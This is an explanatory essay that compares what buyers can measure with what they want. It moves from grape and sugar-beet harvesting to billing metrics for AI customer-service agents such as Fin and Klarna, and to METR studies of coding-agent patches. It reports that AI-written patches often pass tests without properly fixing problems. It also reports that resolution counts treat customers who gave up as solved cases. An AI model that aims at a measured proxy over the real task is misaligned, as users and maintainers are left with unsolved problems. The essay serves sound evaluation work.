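A buyer who can measure a loss can decide whether to accept it. In *Observational Studies on the Mechanization of the Sugar Beet Crop*, Stobbs weighed the dirt that different harvesters lifted with the roots. Hand workers delivered cleaner beets, but Stobbs doubted that this was worth the extra money and time. Dirt is easy to weigh and wash off, so accepting more of it does not put the sugar at risk.

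### Shaking grapes off the vine

A typical grape harvester straddles a row of vines and shakes the berries loose with flexible rods or beaters. The fruit falls onto catching surfaces and conveyors, and fans draw off leaves. Arfelli, Sartini and colleagues (2010), in *Mechanical Harvesting Optimization and Postharvest Treatments to Improve Wine Quality*, estimated that 410 shakes a minute was the best setting for Montuni, an Italian white grape.

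The vineyard has to suit the machine. Growers have to space the rows so the harvester can pass, and train the vines along wires so the fruit hangs where the beaters reach. *Mechanization of pruning, canopy management, and harvest in winegrape vineyards* (Kurtural and Fidelibus, 2021) stresses vineyard design and machine settings because most of the machines are nonselective. With a nonselective harvester, which picks ripe and unripe fruit alike, the grower has to make the fruit uniform or send people in beforehand to cut out the bad bunches.

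UC Davis' *Machines Can Help Wine Grape Industry Survive Labor Shortage* reports that about 90 percent of the wine grapes crushed in the United States are harvested by machine, at roughly half the labor cost of hand picking. Some of the redesign may also improve the fruit. In one San Joaquin Valley experiment, managing the leaves and shoots of Merlot vines by machine doubled the grapes' color, which winemakers consider a sign of quality in red grapes.

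Shaking also breaks berries, which leak juice. Some of the juice may be lost, and the rest is exposed to air and bits of leaf on the way to the winery. Phenols, compounds that affect color and bitterness, pass into the juice and oxidize. SAGWRI's *Influence of mechanical harvesting on quality of white wine* (2021) reports that this oxidation starts just above 16 °C and recommends picking white grapes at night or early in the morning. SAGWRI's *Influence of mechanical harvesting on quality of red wine* (2021) raises less concern about red grapes and describes the belief that harvesters are only good enough for mediocre wine as false.

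Leaves mixed in with machine-picked grapes were an early concern in California. In the 1970s the wine chemist Cornelius Ough was analyzing a "leafiness aroma" in wines made from these grapes, and Science for the People expected his work to help set limits on leaf trash. An Australian guide now sets a benchmark of less than 1 percent leaves, stems and other foreign material, and treats more than 3 percent as unacceptable for quality wine.

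### Hand and machine in alternate rows

The clearest early trial explains why people disagreed about machine-picked wine. In *The effect of mechanical harvesting on wines of Chenin blanc grapes*, Wagener (1980) picked alternate rows of one South African vineyard by hand and by machine in 1977, some in the cool early morning and some in the warm late afternoon. The harvester's fans either ran at high speed, which left 1.8 percent leaf and other material in the grapes, or were off, which left 10 percent. The grapes were then held for 1 or 18 hours before winemaking. Each of the 12 combinations was fermented in duplicate, and 15 experienced judges scored the wines.

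| Temperature at picking and wait | By hand | By machine, fans on | By machine, fans off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 °C, 1 hour | 54.6% | 60.0% | 56.0% |
| 27 °C, 1 hour | 54.7% | 51.3% | 40.0% |
| 17 °C, 18 hours | 53.6% | 39.6% | 33.6% |
| 27 °C, 18 hours | 46.7% | 36.7% | 30.7% |

Differences of less than 6.8 points could be chance, so machine picking did no detectable harm when the grapes were cool and the wait was short, even with a lot of leaf. Warm, leafy grapes made much worse wine after an hour, and an 18-hour wait spoiled all the machine-picked lots. Hand-picked bunches could wait longer because their berries were still whole, while broken berries made up nearly half the weight of the machine's harvest.

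Wagener repeated the trial in 1978 with waits of one to four hours. Warm, leafy lots again scored worst, between 38 and 47 percent. The cool, leafy lots scored 61, 66, 51 and 59 percent as the wait lengthened, which suggests the scores were quite noisy. Wagener called the effect of these short waits inconclusive.

In most later trials of white wine, a well-run machine harvest did little harm to the taste. Arfelli and colleagues ran their Montuni trials in triplicate and found chemical signs of oxidation in the machine-picked wines. Some sensory scores differed significantly, but the researchers judged the differences "not remarkable" and all the wines good. SAGWRI also reports that machine-picked Chenin blanc and Colombar made darker wine, with no noticeable effect on quality.

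Breaking the berries can help Sauvignon blanc. In *Effects of mechanical harvesting on ‘Sauvignon blanc’ aroma*, Herbst-Johnstone, Araujo and colleagues (2013) studied grapes and juice from five locations in Marlborough, New Zealand. They report that machine-picked fruit often gave wines with more of two compounds that smell of passion fruit and grapefruit, aromas that are part of the region's style. Wines from heavily pressed juice had much less of both compounds. These were chemical measurements, and other compounds also affect the fruity aroma, but the results suggest that hand picking does not always make the better wine.

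Topan, Bunea and colleagues (2025) were more favorable to hand picking in *A Groundbreaking Comparative Investigation of Manual Versus Mechanized Grape Harvesting*. They compared four varieties in Romania and recommended hand picking for sensitive or premium grapes, although machines cut the cost per ton by about 38 percent. They based this recommendation largely on sugar, acidity and other chemistry. Pickers can choose riper bunches, which helps explain the higher sugar in hand-picked grapes, but a difference of a few grams per liter in the juice does not show that anyone would prefer the wine.

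### Sorting after the harvest

Wineries can also remove leaves and bad berries after picking. An optical sorter checks berries for color, size and shape as they pass on a belt. A winemaker quoted by Wines & Vines estimated that sorting berries by hand takes 10 to 20 people, while an optical sorter needs four or five and works three to six times faster.

Hendrickson, Lerno and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of mechanical harvesting and optical berry sorting*, tested this on Pinot noir from California's Russian River Valley. They picked by hand, with a standard harvester, and with a harvester that had a cleaning and sorting system on board. They then optically sorted half the grapes from each method, making six treatments. Three months after bottling, a descriptive panel, which rates the strength of particular aromas and tastes, found significant differences in only 2 of 18 attributes. Wine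 from hand-picked grapes had more tropical fruit aroma, and wine from sorted grapes had a less saturated color. At the usual 5 percent threshold, testing 18 attributes would produce about one significant difference by chance. Optical sorting also reduced or removed most of the chemical differences between harvest methods.

Sorting may make little difference when the fruit is already good, even if it appears to remedy the machine's faults. *The Impact of Optical Berry Sorting on Red Wine Composition* (2021) used only hand-picked grapes, from three red varieties. The sorter rejected 14.9 percent of the Grenache, 3.9 percent of the Barbera and 1.5 percent of the Cabernet Sauvignon. The researchers made wine from sorted grapes, unsorted grapes and the rejects, and gave two fermentations of each to blind panels of 10 or 11 people, who tasted from black glasses. The panelists had difficulty telling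 the wines apart, even those made from the rejects. The fruit was in good condition before sorting, and the sorter may have thrown out sound Grenache berries, so the result is weak evidence about sorting a rotten or unevenly ripe crop.

A Tuscan trial shows how much the season matters. In *Comparison of grape harvesting and sorting methods* (2015), Parenti, Spugnoli and colleagues picked Sangiovese grapes by hand and by machine in two years, with 12 replicates a year. They examined the grapes but did not taste the wine.

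| | By hand, 2009 | By machine, 2009 | By hand, 2010 | By machine, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unripe or damaged berries | 33.8% | 54.4% | 82.7% | 80.8% |
| Leaves, stems and other material, grams per kilogram | 10.6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 11.9 |

In 2009, a warm year, pickers could see which grapes to leave behind. In 2010 few grapes ripened fully and the good and bad ones looked alike, so the pickers lost their advantage. The estate also used a different harvester each year, which may explain why the figures for leaves and stems reversed. Four workers at a sorting table made no significant difference in either year, but a machine that separates berries by density (riper ones sink) reduced the share of substandard fruit in both. People don't always inspect better than machines, particularly when they can't see the quality that matters.

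### What the tests leave out

A factory can measure the sugar in beets as a single number, and more is better. Wine quality has no equivalent measure. Panels can tell whether two wines differ in bitterness or fruit aroma, but in the sorting trials they tasted the wines two to four months after bottling, so they could not detect a difference that appears only after ten years in a cellar.

Some growers also care whether wines from different sites taste distinct, which comparing wines from a single vineyard cannot test. In *Jefford on Monday*, Didier Séguier of the Chablis producer William Fèvre says machine harvesting "muddies the difference between terroirs," meaning the character that each site gives its wine. To test this, researchers would have to harvest several sites both by hand and by machine and see whether tasters could still tell the sites apart. Jefford finds some machine-harvested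 Chablis delicious, and hand picking there costs three times as much. A producer who wants whole bunches may eventually be able to improve the machine instead of giving them up. International Wine Challenge describes a Slovenian prototype that cuts the stems and leaves the bunches intact.

A buyer's test also covers only what arrives at the factory or winery, so sugar readings and tasting scores don't measure how many workers a machine displaces. Single-germ seed reduced the spring work that people had been paid to do, and Science for the People counted sugar beets and wine grapes among the harvests whose mechanization together displaced tens of thousands of California farmworkers. Growers now often mechanize because they cannot find workers, so the same machine may displace fewer people today.

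The buyers' tests would not detect damage to the soil either. One harvester described in Fruit & Vine's *Advanced mechanical harvester showcased to vineyards* weighs 9.5 tonnes, enough to compact wet ground between the rows, and the harm may not show in the grapes for years. Even a change that protects the wine can burden other people. Picking at night keeps white grapes cool, but the noise can disturb people who live beside the vineyard.

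## Customer service: what counts as a resolved conversation

A sugar factory can test a load of beets before paying for it, but a company that uses an AI agent to answer its customers has no equivalent test, because usually only the customer knows whether the problem was solved, and many leave without saying. The goal is for the refund to arrive, the password to work, or the customer to at least understand why the company won't do what they asked. Sellers of AI agents need something they can count in large numbers and bill for, so they count "resolved" conversations, and their rules for counting have become the specification.

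### How Fin counts a resolution

Intercom sells customer service software, and its AI agent, Fin, answers questions for more than 7,000 teams. Intercom charges businesses 99 cents for each conversation Fin resolves. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a resolution is "confirmed" if the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks." It is "assumed" if the customer gets an answer and leaves without asking for more help. When Fin works inside another company's helpdesk software, Intercom assumes a resolution after 24 hours of silence, according to its *Fin pricing*.

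Several safeguards make this stricter than counting every chat that no employee touched. Fin has to give an actual answer, so Intercom can't charge for a reply to a greeting. Intercom also doesn't charge if Fin's last message was a clarifying question that the customer never answered, or if Fin detects frustration and passes the customer to a person. If a customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution, even in a later billing period. The rules also give Intercom a reason to improve Fin, since Intercom earns nothing when a poor answer leads the customer to ask for a person.

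The weak point is how the rules treat silence.

| What the customer does | How Intercom counts it | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Replies "Ok thanks" | Confirmed resolution | $0.99 |
| Reads the answer, solves the problem and leaves | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
| Reads the answer, gives up and leaves | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
| Reads the answer, leaves, then phones or starts a new chat | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
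| Returns to the same conversation for more help | Resolution deducted | None |
| Asks for a person and reaches one | Escalation | None |
| Asks for a person, then ignores a request for details | Resolution | $0.99 |

Sher confirms that Intercom charges for a customer who is frustrated with Fin's answer and just leaves (the third row). She advises businesses to write rules that send frustrated customers to a person sooner, which helps only if the frustration shows in what the customer types.

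The last row applies when a business has set Fin to collect information before a handoff. It is hard to reconcile with Intercom's promise on the same page never to charge when a customer explicitly asks for a human. It is also the clearest failure in the table, because the customer said what they needed and left without getting it.

Intercom keeps some obvious failures out of Fin's resolution count. Its guide to Fin's metrics describes a separate measure, deflection, which includes resolved conversations as well as those where the customer left before getting an answer or after reacting negatively to one. Deflection is a fair measure of how much work Fin keeps away from the staff, but it would be a perverse measure of help because it rises when an angry customer gives up.

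### Zendesk's second reading

Zendesk, a competitor, charges for "automated resolutions." For its standard messaging agents, it counts a conversation as resolved after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI evaluation also confirms that the agent's response was relevant. For its advanced agents, a language model reads the conversation at the end of the session and judges whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request without a human. By default, a session ends two hours after the first message in a chat and 72 hours after the first message in an email exchange.

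A second reading can catch failures that Fin's rule would miss, such as when a customer asks about a missing parcel, gets an article about changing an address and leaves. But a relevant answer may not solve the problem, and even a good reader knows only what is in the transcript. If an agent tells someone to restart a router, the transcript looks the same whether or not the internet comes back. Two hours is also a short wait when the customer can't test a fix until the next day.

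Zendesk treats one person's visits through different channels, browsers or devices as separate interactions. A chat already counted as resolved therefore stays resolved even if the customer gave up on it and sent an email, as with Fin. A business has good reason to check a sample itself, because Zendesk's rules give no error rate for the evaluation and Zendesk earns money from each conversation that passes, though this isn't evidence that the evaluation is lenient.

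### From 33 percent to 50 percent

In mid-2026 Intercom changed how it calculates Fin's resolution rate. Sher, in *Update to Fin performance metrics*, gives the formula

automation rate = involvement rate × resolution rate.

The automation rate is the share of all conversations that Fin resolves. The involvement rate is the share in which Fin takes part, and the resolution rate is the share of those that it resolves. In Sher's example, a business has 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin was active in 750, had a chance to answer in 500 and resolved 250.

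| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement rate | 750 ÷ 1,000 = 75% | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% |
| Resolution rate | 250 ÷ 750 = 33% | 250 ÷ 500 = 50% |
| Automation rate | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25% | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25% |

The resolution rate rises by half although Fin resolves exactly the same conversations. Intercom no longer counts the other 250 because they gave no information about the quality of Fin's answers. The business might have told Fin to send a certain topic straight to the staff, or a customer might have typed "Hi" without asking anything. Counting these conversations made it harder for a manager to tell whether Fin was answering badly or rarely getting the chance to answer. The new dashboards list what kept Fin from answering.

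That is a good reason, because a business that sends every fraud report to a person shouldn't mark Fin down for not answering them. Intercom also made the change openly. It did not change the definition of a resolution or its billing, and it let users switch the standard dashboards back to the old figures until August 3.

The new rate is easier to misread, however, because it depends more on which conversations a business lets Fin attempt. Suppose that 200 of the 500 conversations in the example are difficult and Fin resolves only 20 of them. If the business writes a rule sending all 200 to its staff, Fin resolves 230 of the remaining 300. Its resolution rate rises from 50 to 77 percent, although its answers have not improved. The automation rate falls from 25 to 23 percent. Under the old definition, the resolution rate would also have fallen, from 33 to 31 percent.

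The new rule may well be right for customers with difficult problems, but a director who sees only the resolution rate would conclude that Fin had improved enormously. The new rate also leaves out customers who ask for a person before asking a question, some of them because earlier chatbots let them down. Their distrust now shows up only as lower involvement.

The automation rate is safer for comparing one business or one year with another. Intercom reported an average resolution rate of 67 percent across its customers in March 2026, before the change, and that figure is not comparable with an average calculated the new way. Both rates still count assumed resolutions, so neither measures how many people got their problem solved.

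### Paying for some handoffs

Intercom made a larger change to its billing that March. It had charged only when Fin resolved a conversation without a human, but it now charges for "outcomes," which include resolutions and some conversations that Fin passes to a person. In *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026), Intercom's chief technology officer, Darragh Curran, argues that full automation isn't always appropriate. In a disputed transaction, for example, Fin might gather the facts and update other systems, and company policy might then require an employee to approve the result. Intercom earned nothing for that work under the old pricing.

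Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of contracts supports part of this argument. A seller paid only for conversations handled without a human agent has a reason to keep agents out, even when a customer needs one to settle a dispute. Paying the seller the same 99 cents for a well-prepared handoff weakens that incentive.

But an outcome now means that Fin completed the steps the business set up for it. When Fin hands a dispute to an employee, the customer may be better off than before, but the dispute is still unresolved. The charge also depends on where the business wrote its instructions. A handoff costs 99 cents if it's part of a Procedure, Intercom's name for a set of steps that Fin follows, but is free if it comes from an escalation rule for the whole workspace, even though the customer would notice no difference.

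Pricing for sales conversations has moved even further from whether a problem was solved. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin finds that a prospective buyer meets the business's criteria and routes them accordingly, and 99 cents when it finds that they don't.

This is a mild case of specification drift. What Intercom bills for has moved from solving the customer's problem toward completing the machine's steps, although Intercom announced the change and gave a sensible reason for it. The businesses that pay for Fin can read the rules and change their settings, but their customers can't, and depend on someone at the business to check what happens after a handoff. Fin's resolution rate still excludes handoffs, which makes checking easier as long as nobody reports the number of outcomes as the number of problems solved.

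### What two businesses found when they checked

In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, Intercom customer bosbeest (2025) reports reviewing four weeks of conversations by hand. Fin had taken part in 40, and Intercom had marked 16 of them (40 percent) as resolved. In bosbeest's judgment, Fin had not solved 9 of those 16. That leaves 7 resolutions out of 40, or 17.5 percent, though the post gives 12.5 percent.

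Intercom had also misstated its rules at an event that month, saying it would not charge for a conversation if an employee replied after Fin. It retracted this in the post's thread. An employee's reply doesn't affect the charge unless the customer has asked for more help, so a business can notice a bad answer, correct it and still pay for a resolution.

Forty conversations at one business can't show how often Fin fails elsewhere, and another user reported a much better experience. That user was replying to evidueMaker (2026), who asked in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* whether anyone had measured such returns. The user's company has about 2,000 conversations a month, and a few audits typically found only a handful marked resolved while the customer was still struggling. In most of these, the user wrote, Fin had given a good answer that the customer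 didn't follow or didn't like.

The two businesses may have been judging different things. If the standard is a correct answer, a conversation counts as a success even when the customer couldn't follow the directions. By the customer's standard, it failed because the problem remains. But some correct answers are unwelcome. A customer who is told that the refund period has ended may contact the company five more times, and that doesn't show that Fin made a mistake. An audit needs to separate these cases, because the business can fix directions that many people fail to follow.

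Nobody in the thread had measured how often customers return by another route. evidueMaker disclosed an interest in building a product to measure this. One participant described a method. A business exports the conversations that Fin resolved, matches the customers with its phone, email and other chat records, and flags anyone who made contact again within 72 hours, then repeats the count using a seven-day window. Someone then has to read a sample, since a second contact may be about a new problem.

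Another participant pointed out that Fin can now issue refunds and cancel subscriptions. A customer who is told a refund is on its way may leave happy even if the payment system never sent it. The only reliable check is to compare the conversation with the payment record.

Intercom has responded to part of this demand. Osmundsen (2026) asked in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* for a report counting customers who open a new conversation within a chosen period after Fin resolved their last one. Intercom marked the request "Released" in June 2026. Such a report covers new chats but not phone calls logged in a different system.

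### Better ratings, same number of returns

The best recent evidence on repeat contact comes from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,940 of its customer service agents, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, about half the agents, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. They could send, edit or ignore the suggestions. Two of the six researchers work for Alibaba, so the study isn't fully independent, but random assignment makes it much stronger evidence than a company's before-and-after figures.

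Access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a problem by 7.9 percent and the length of the whole chat by 1.1 percent. The average rating rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. These average effects are small partly because agents used the suggestions in fewer than a third of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that, for agents who used the assistant because they had access, going from never using it to using it in every chat would raise ratings by 0.184 points.

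Customers were a little happier, but neither estimate shows a significant change in the share who came back with the same issue within three days. Ni and colleagues take this to mean that AI can improve the experience of getting help without resolving more problems. The higher ratings are a real gain, since customers value a quicker, more pleasant chat. But they are poor evidence that the company solved more problems, and customers rated only about 15 percent of chats.

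Intercom treats a reply such as "Ok thanks" as confirmation that Fin solved the problem. At Alibaba, customers whose agents had the assistant sent more short affirmative replies, along with shorter messages and fewer pictures. The increase in affirmative replies was not associated with fewer returns. Some of these replies probably came in the middle of a chat, so they aren't equivalent to Fin's confirmed resolutions, but they are a reason to be cautious about treating a polite reply as evidence that the problem was solved.

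The overall rating also hid losses among agents whose ratings had been in the top fifth before the experiment. Their ratings fell and their three-day returns rose. When they used the assistant, they spent more time away in other chats, and their customers waited longer for replies.

Alibaba's figures also show how hard it is to solve customers' problems. About 38 percent of chats led to another contact about the same issue within three days, even though people conducted all of them. A business that finds many of Fin's resolutions to be false should therefore check how many of the cases its employees closed were also unresolved. Ni and colleagues note that an earlier study by Brynjolfsson and others of an AI assistant for technical support agents found more resolutions per hour, but little average change in satisfaction or in the share of problems resolved.

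Repeat contact is also an imperfect measure, because customers who give up don't come back. A company could therefore lower its repeat rate by making its service discouraging enough. The measure works better if the company also messages customers a few days later to ask whether the problem is gone, or tracks how many close their accounts.

No independent study seems to have measured repeat contact or complaints after conversations handled entirely by Fin or by Klarna's AI agent, the best known in customer service.

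### Klarna's two-minute conversations

Klarna is a Swedish bank best known for letting shoppers buy now and pay later. On February 27, 2024, a month after launching its AI assistant, it published results that The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna's AI chatbot* quotes in full. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11 and were as satisfied as with human agents. Repeat inquiries had dropped 25 percent. OpenAI, whose models run the assistant, published the same results, along with Klarna's estimate that the assistant would improve profit by $40 million that year.

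Much of the time saved was time customers had spent waiting. In Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, Siemiatkowski explained that human agents often handle several chats at once, so customers wait for replies. He gave the earlier average as 14 minutes. To prepare for the assistant, Klarna also rewrote its manuals in enough detail for a newcomer to follow, because the assistant starts each day with no information about the company. This is a harmless kind of task redesign, and Siemiatkowski said it improved the human agents' work too.

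Siemiatkowski said Klarna's most important condition for launching the assistant was that customers be at least as satisfied with it as with a human agent. He also expected human agents to remain for a long time. About 30 percent of customers were not using the assistant, most often because they began by typing "Agent" to get a person. He thought many of them did so because they remembered bad chatbots.

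The drop in repeat inquiries is the most relevant of Klarna's claims, because it concerns whether problems stay solved. But Klarna's list gives no time window or comparison group. Fifteen months later, a spokesperson told CX Dive that response times had improved by 82 percent and repeat issues had fallen by 25 percent since launch. A drop from 11 minutes to 2 is 82 percent, so the spokesperson may have been repeating the first month's results.

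By then Siemiatkowski had changed his emphasis. In May 2025 he told Bloomberg that cost had been too dominant a factor in organizing customer service and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). Klarna planned to recruit people so that customers could always reach a human. It began with a pilot of two freelance agents, and a spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first."

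Klarna maintained throughout that satisfaction had not dropped, but an average can hold steady while quality falls for some customers. Suppose that 80 percent of chats are simple and that quick answers raise their rating from 4.0 to 4.2, while the rating for the difficult 20 percent falls from 4.0 to 3.2. The overall average remains 4.0. A pattern like this fits the criticism that Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, made in CX Dive (2025). She said customers had complained of generic answers and of an assistant that couldn't handle more complicated questions, though she thought AI suited the simple ones well. A minimum rating for each type of request could protect people with unusual problems, which a minimum overall average can't do. A guaranteed way to reach a person can also protect them.

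Klarna's savings are real but less dramatic than the headlines. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. The accounts it published with its third-quarter results show spending on customer service and operations rising 20 percent in a year, from $44 million to $53 million. Active customers grew by 32 percent over the same period, so spending per customer fell by about 9 percent.

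Accounts differ on how much this hurt workers. CX Dive reports that Klarna laid off service representatives who had valuable knowledge of the company. Siemiatkowski says nobody at Klarna lost a job, because the company bought less work from outside contractors and didn't replace people who left. At least some of the reduction fell on the contractors' employees, who he said in 2024 had plenty of other clients to work for.

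Klarna has since expanded both its AI and human service. *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a plan in which AI provides basic service and people provide a "VIP" service, with some of Klarna's keenest customers working part-time as agents. Siemiatkowski again said the company had focused too much on cost, and reported that satisfaction scores for these agents were excellent. By May 2026 the assistant was handling 80 percent of service chats, up from two-thirds, according to WhiteSight's *Klarna Strategy Playbook 2026* (2026), which draws on Klarna's annual report and press releases.

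On November 17, 2026, Klarna opened a waitlist for another AI assistant, which works through WhatsApp and iMessage. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026) reports that the assistant will help with shopping, returns and bookings, and that only a few early users have it so far. Returns and bookings leave a record outside the conversation, so Klarna will be able to check whether the refund arrived or the restaurant has the reservation, rather than infer it from the customer not writing back.

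## Software agents: passing tests and finishing the work

Anyone can check software by running it, which is more direct than relying on a customer's silence. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands with little supervision. Developers usually check whether it has fixed a bug by running automated tests, which are small programs that give the code an input and compare the result with the right answer. The people responsible for the project also have to read, repair and extend the code for years, and tests check very little of how easy that will be.

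### Why tests became the standard

SWE-bench Verified, long one of the best-known benchmarks for coding agents, has 500 problems from open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the model gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood before someone fixed it. The model then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and the benchmark runs two sets of tests. The first set failed before the human fix and should now pass. The second set passed before the fix and should still pass, which checks that the patch hasn't broken anything those tests cover.

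METR's *Research Update* (2025), from a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, notes that tests are reusable, run quickly and need no human reviewer. These advantages also make them useful for training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts far faster than a person could, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. METR expected models trained this way to do better on work that software can grade than on work it can't, much as the tomato breeder put effort only into the traits that buyers paid for.

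Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write a project's tests to check one change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10 percent of SWE-bench Verified's tasks were flawed. According to Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, such flaws had limited the benchmark's value for measuring progress in the best models by early 2026.

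### A patch that passed 26 tests

One of METR's examples comes from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library. The task was to write a function that cuts out part of a text by counting characters as a reader sees them. A computer may store a family emoji as several joined emoji, so an ordinary cut can split it. The project's developers had written 26 test cases, including Hindi text, emoji with different skin tones, and cuts that run past the end of the text.

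An agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a function that passed all the tests, but METR judged that it was not ready to merge into the project. The agent ignored the library's existing function for counting characters and wrote a longer routine that located every character boundary. It also added unnecessary checks on the inputs, made formatting errors, and left the documentation and its own tests below the project's standard. METR estimated that someone would need 15 minutes to fix all this.

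The duplicated routine is a fault that matters later. If a developer finds a mistake in how the library counts characters, they will correct the existing function and may not know that a second routine does the same job. Today's tests can't detect the problem because both routines currently give the right answer.

In another patch, the agent had to write a function that performs an operation on every item in a list. Its version returned the list at the end and skipped empty positions, while the human version did neither. The instructions and the tests didn't settle which behavior was right, and METR's reviewer thought the agent's choices were defensible. But once other programs depend on a function's behavior, changing it can break them. A maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into a project, therefore has to consider which behavior users should be able to rely on.

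### Fifteen patches, none ready to merge

These examples come from a study of 18 tasks, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from hypothesis, a Python testing library. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, and averaged 1.3 hours. The agent did not see the tests. Its attempts passed them 38 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR discarded attempts in which the agent had found the human solution online.

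METR's staff then picked one attempt at random for each task and reviewed 15 of these attempts. Four had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was good enough to merge without further work.

| Problem found in review | 4 patches that passed the tests | 11 patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
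| Formatting or similar errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other faults in code quality | 50% | 64% |

In the rows below the first, patches that passed were not much better than patches that failed. Four passing patches are too few to establish a rate, but they give no sign that passing tests can replace checking the other qualities. Instructions didn't guarantee those qualities either. METR had told the agent to run the project's formatting checks, but three of the four passing patches still had formatting errors.

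An unfinished patch can still save time. METR estimated that the four passing patches needed 26 minutes of repair on average, compared with 1.3 hours for the original work. A developer could save up to 52 minutes, less the time it takes to read and understand the patch. Across all 15 patches, the average repair was 42 minutes, which reduces the maximum saving to 36 minutes. METR considers these estimates very rough. They also don't show who does the repairs. A contributor can generate a patch in minutes and send it to a volunteer maintainer, who then has to find out what is wrong with it.

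Both projects are large and have unusually high standards. Someone who wants a one-time script to rename a folder of photographs may need only code that works.

### Asking the maintainers

METR's staff did not maintain the projects they reviewed for, so a larger study used maintainers as reviewers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems. Two maintained scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; one maintained Sphinx, a documentation tool; and one maintained pytest, a testing tool. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

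The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. Reviewers evidently disagree, or apply different standards to old code. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 68 percent, so a model with a merge rate of 34 percent would score 50. Merge rates averaged 35 percentage points below test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

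METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
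| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The horizons are unstable because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, so small differences between models mean little. The large difference between the last two columns is METR's firmest finding from this analysis.

Maintainers rejected some patches for style, but others had more serious faults. Some passed the tests without properly fixing the problem, and some broke other parts of the code. Test results and maintainer approval also don't always improve together. Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more problems than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because many of the newly passing ones had poor code quality. Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more problems than Opus 4, and its main improvement was in code quality.

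METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents, but other parts of the comparison put the agents at a disadvantage. Each agent had a single attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. Maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, and they couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing code a maintainer would accept. The tests might also have rejected good patches, but in a separate sample covering 27 problems, METR found only one problem where this had happened.

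### Models of late 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the maintainer study with the models of late 2026, so the current size of the gap is unknown. METR's trend is too uncertain to estimate it from. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, which would mean a widening gap, but the difference falls to about 4 points among models that were the best available when released, which could easily be due to chance.

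Test scores are now very high on some real work. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs on tasks from Ruby on Rails, a widely used framework for building websites. According to InfoQ (2026), OpenAI reported a score of 74.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark.

Results that score well can still differ in ways that matter to a maintainer. In September 2026 Gradle, which makes a software build tool, gave Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra the same one-line documentation bug. Both fixed it, and an independent judge graded both a success, but Gradle found the two results quite different and considered which one it would merge.

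Reviews of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, are mixed in a similar way. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked it first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks but called it bad at software engineering. The developer Theo Browne called it OpenAI's worst release ever, but said that its code quality had improved markedly and that it caught problems in code review that other models missed. His comments appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026).

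Evidence from outside coding also suggests that a model can score well on benchmarks and still not produce finished work. Epoch AI tested models on jobs its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models scored 65 percent on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard. Code has probably improved since METR's study, but there is no good evidence that the gap between passing tests and finishing the work has closed.

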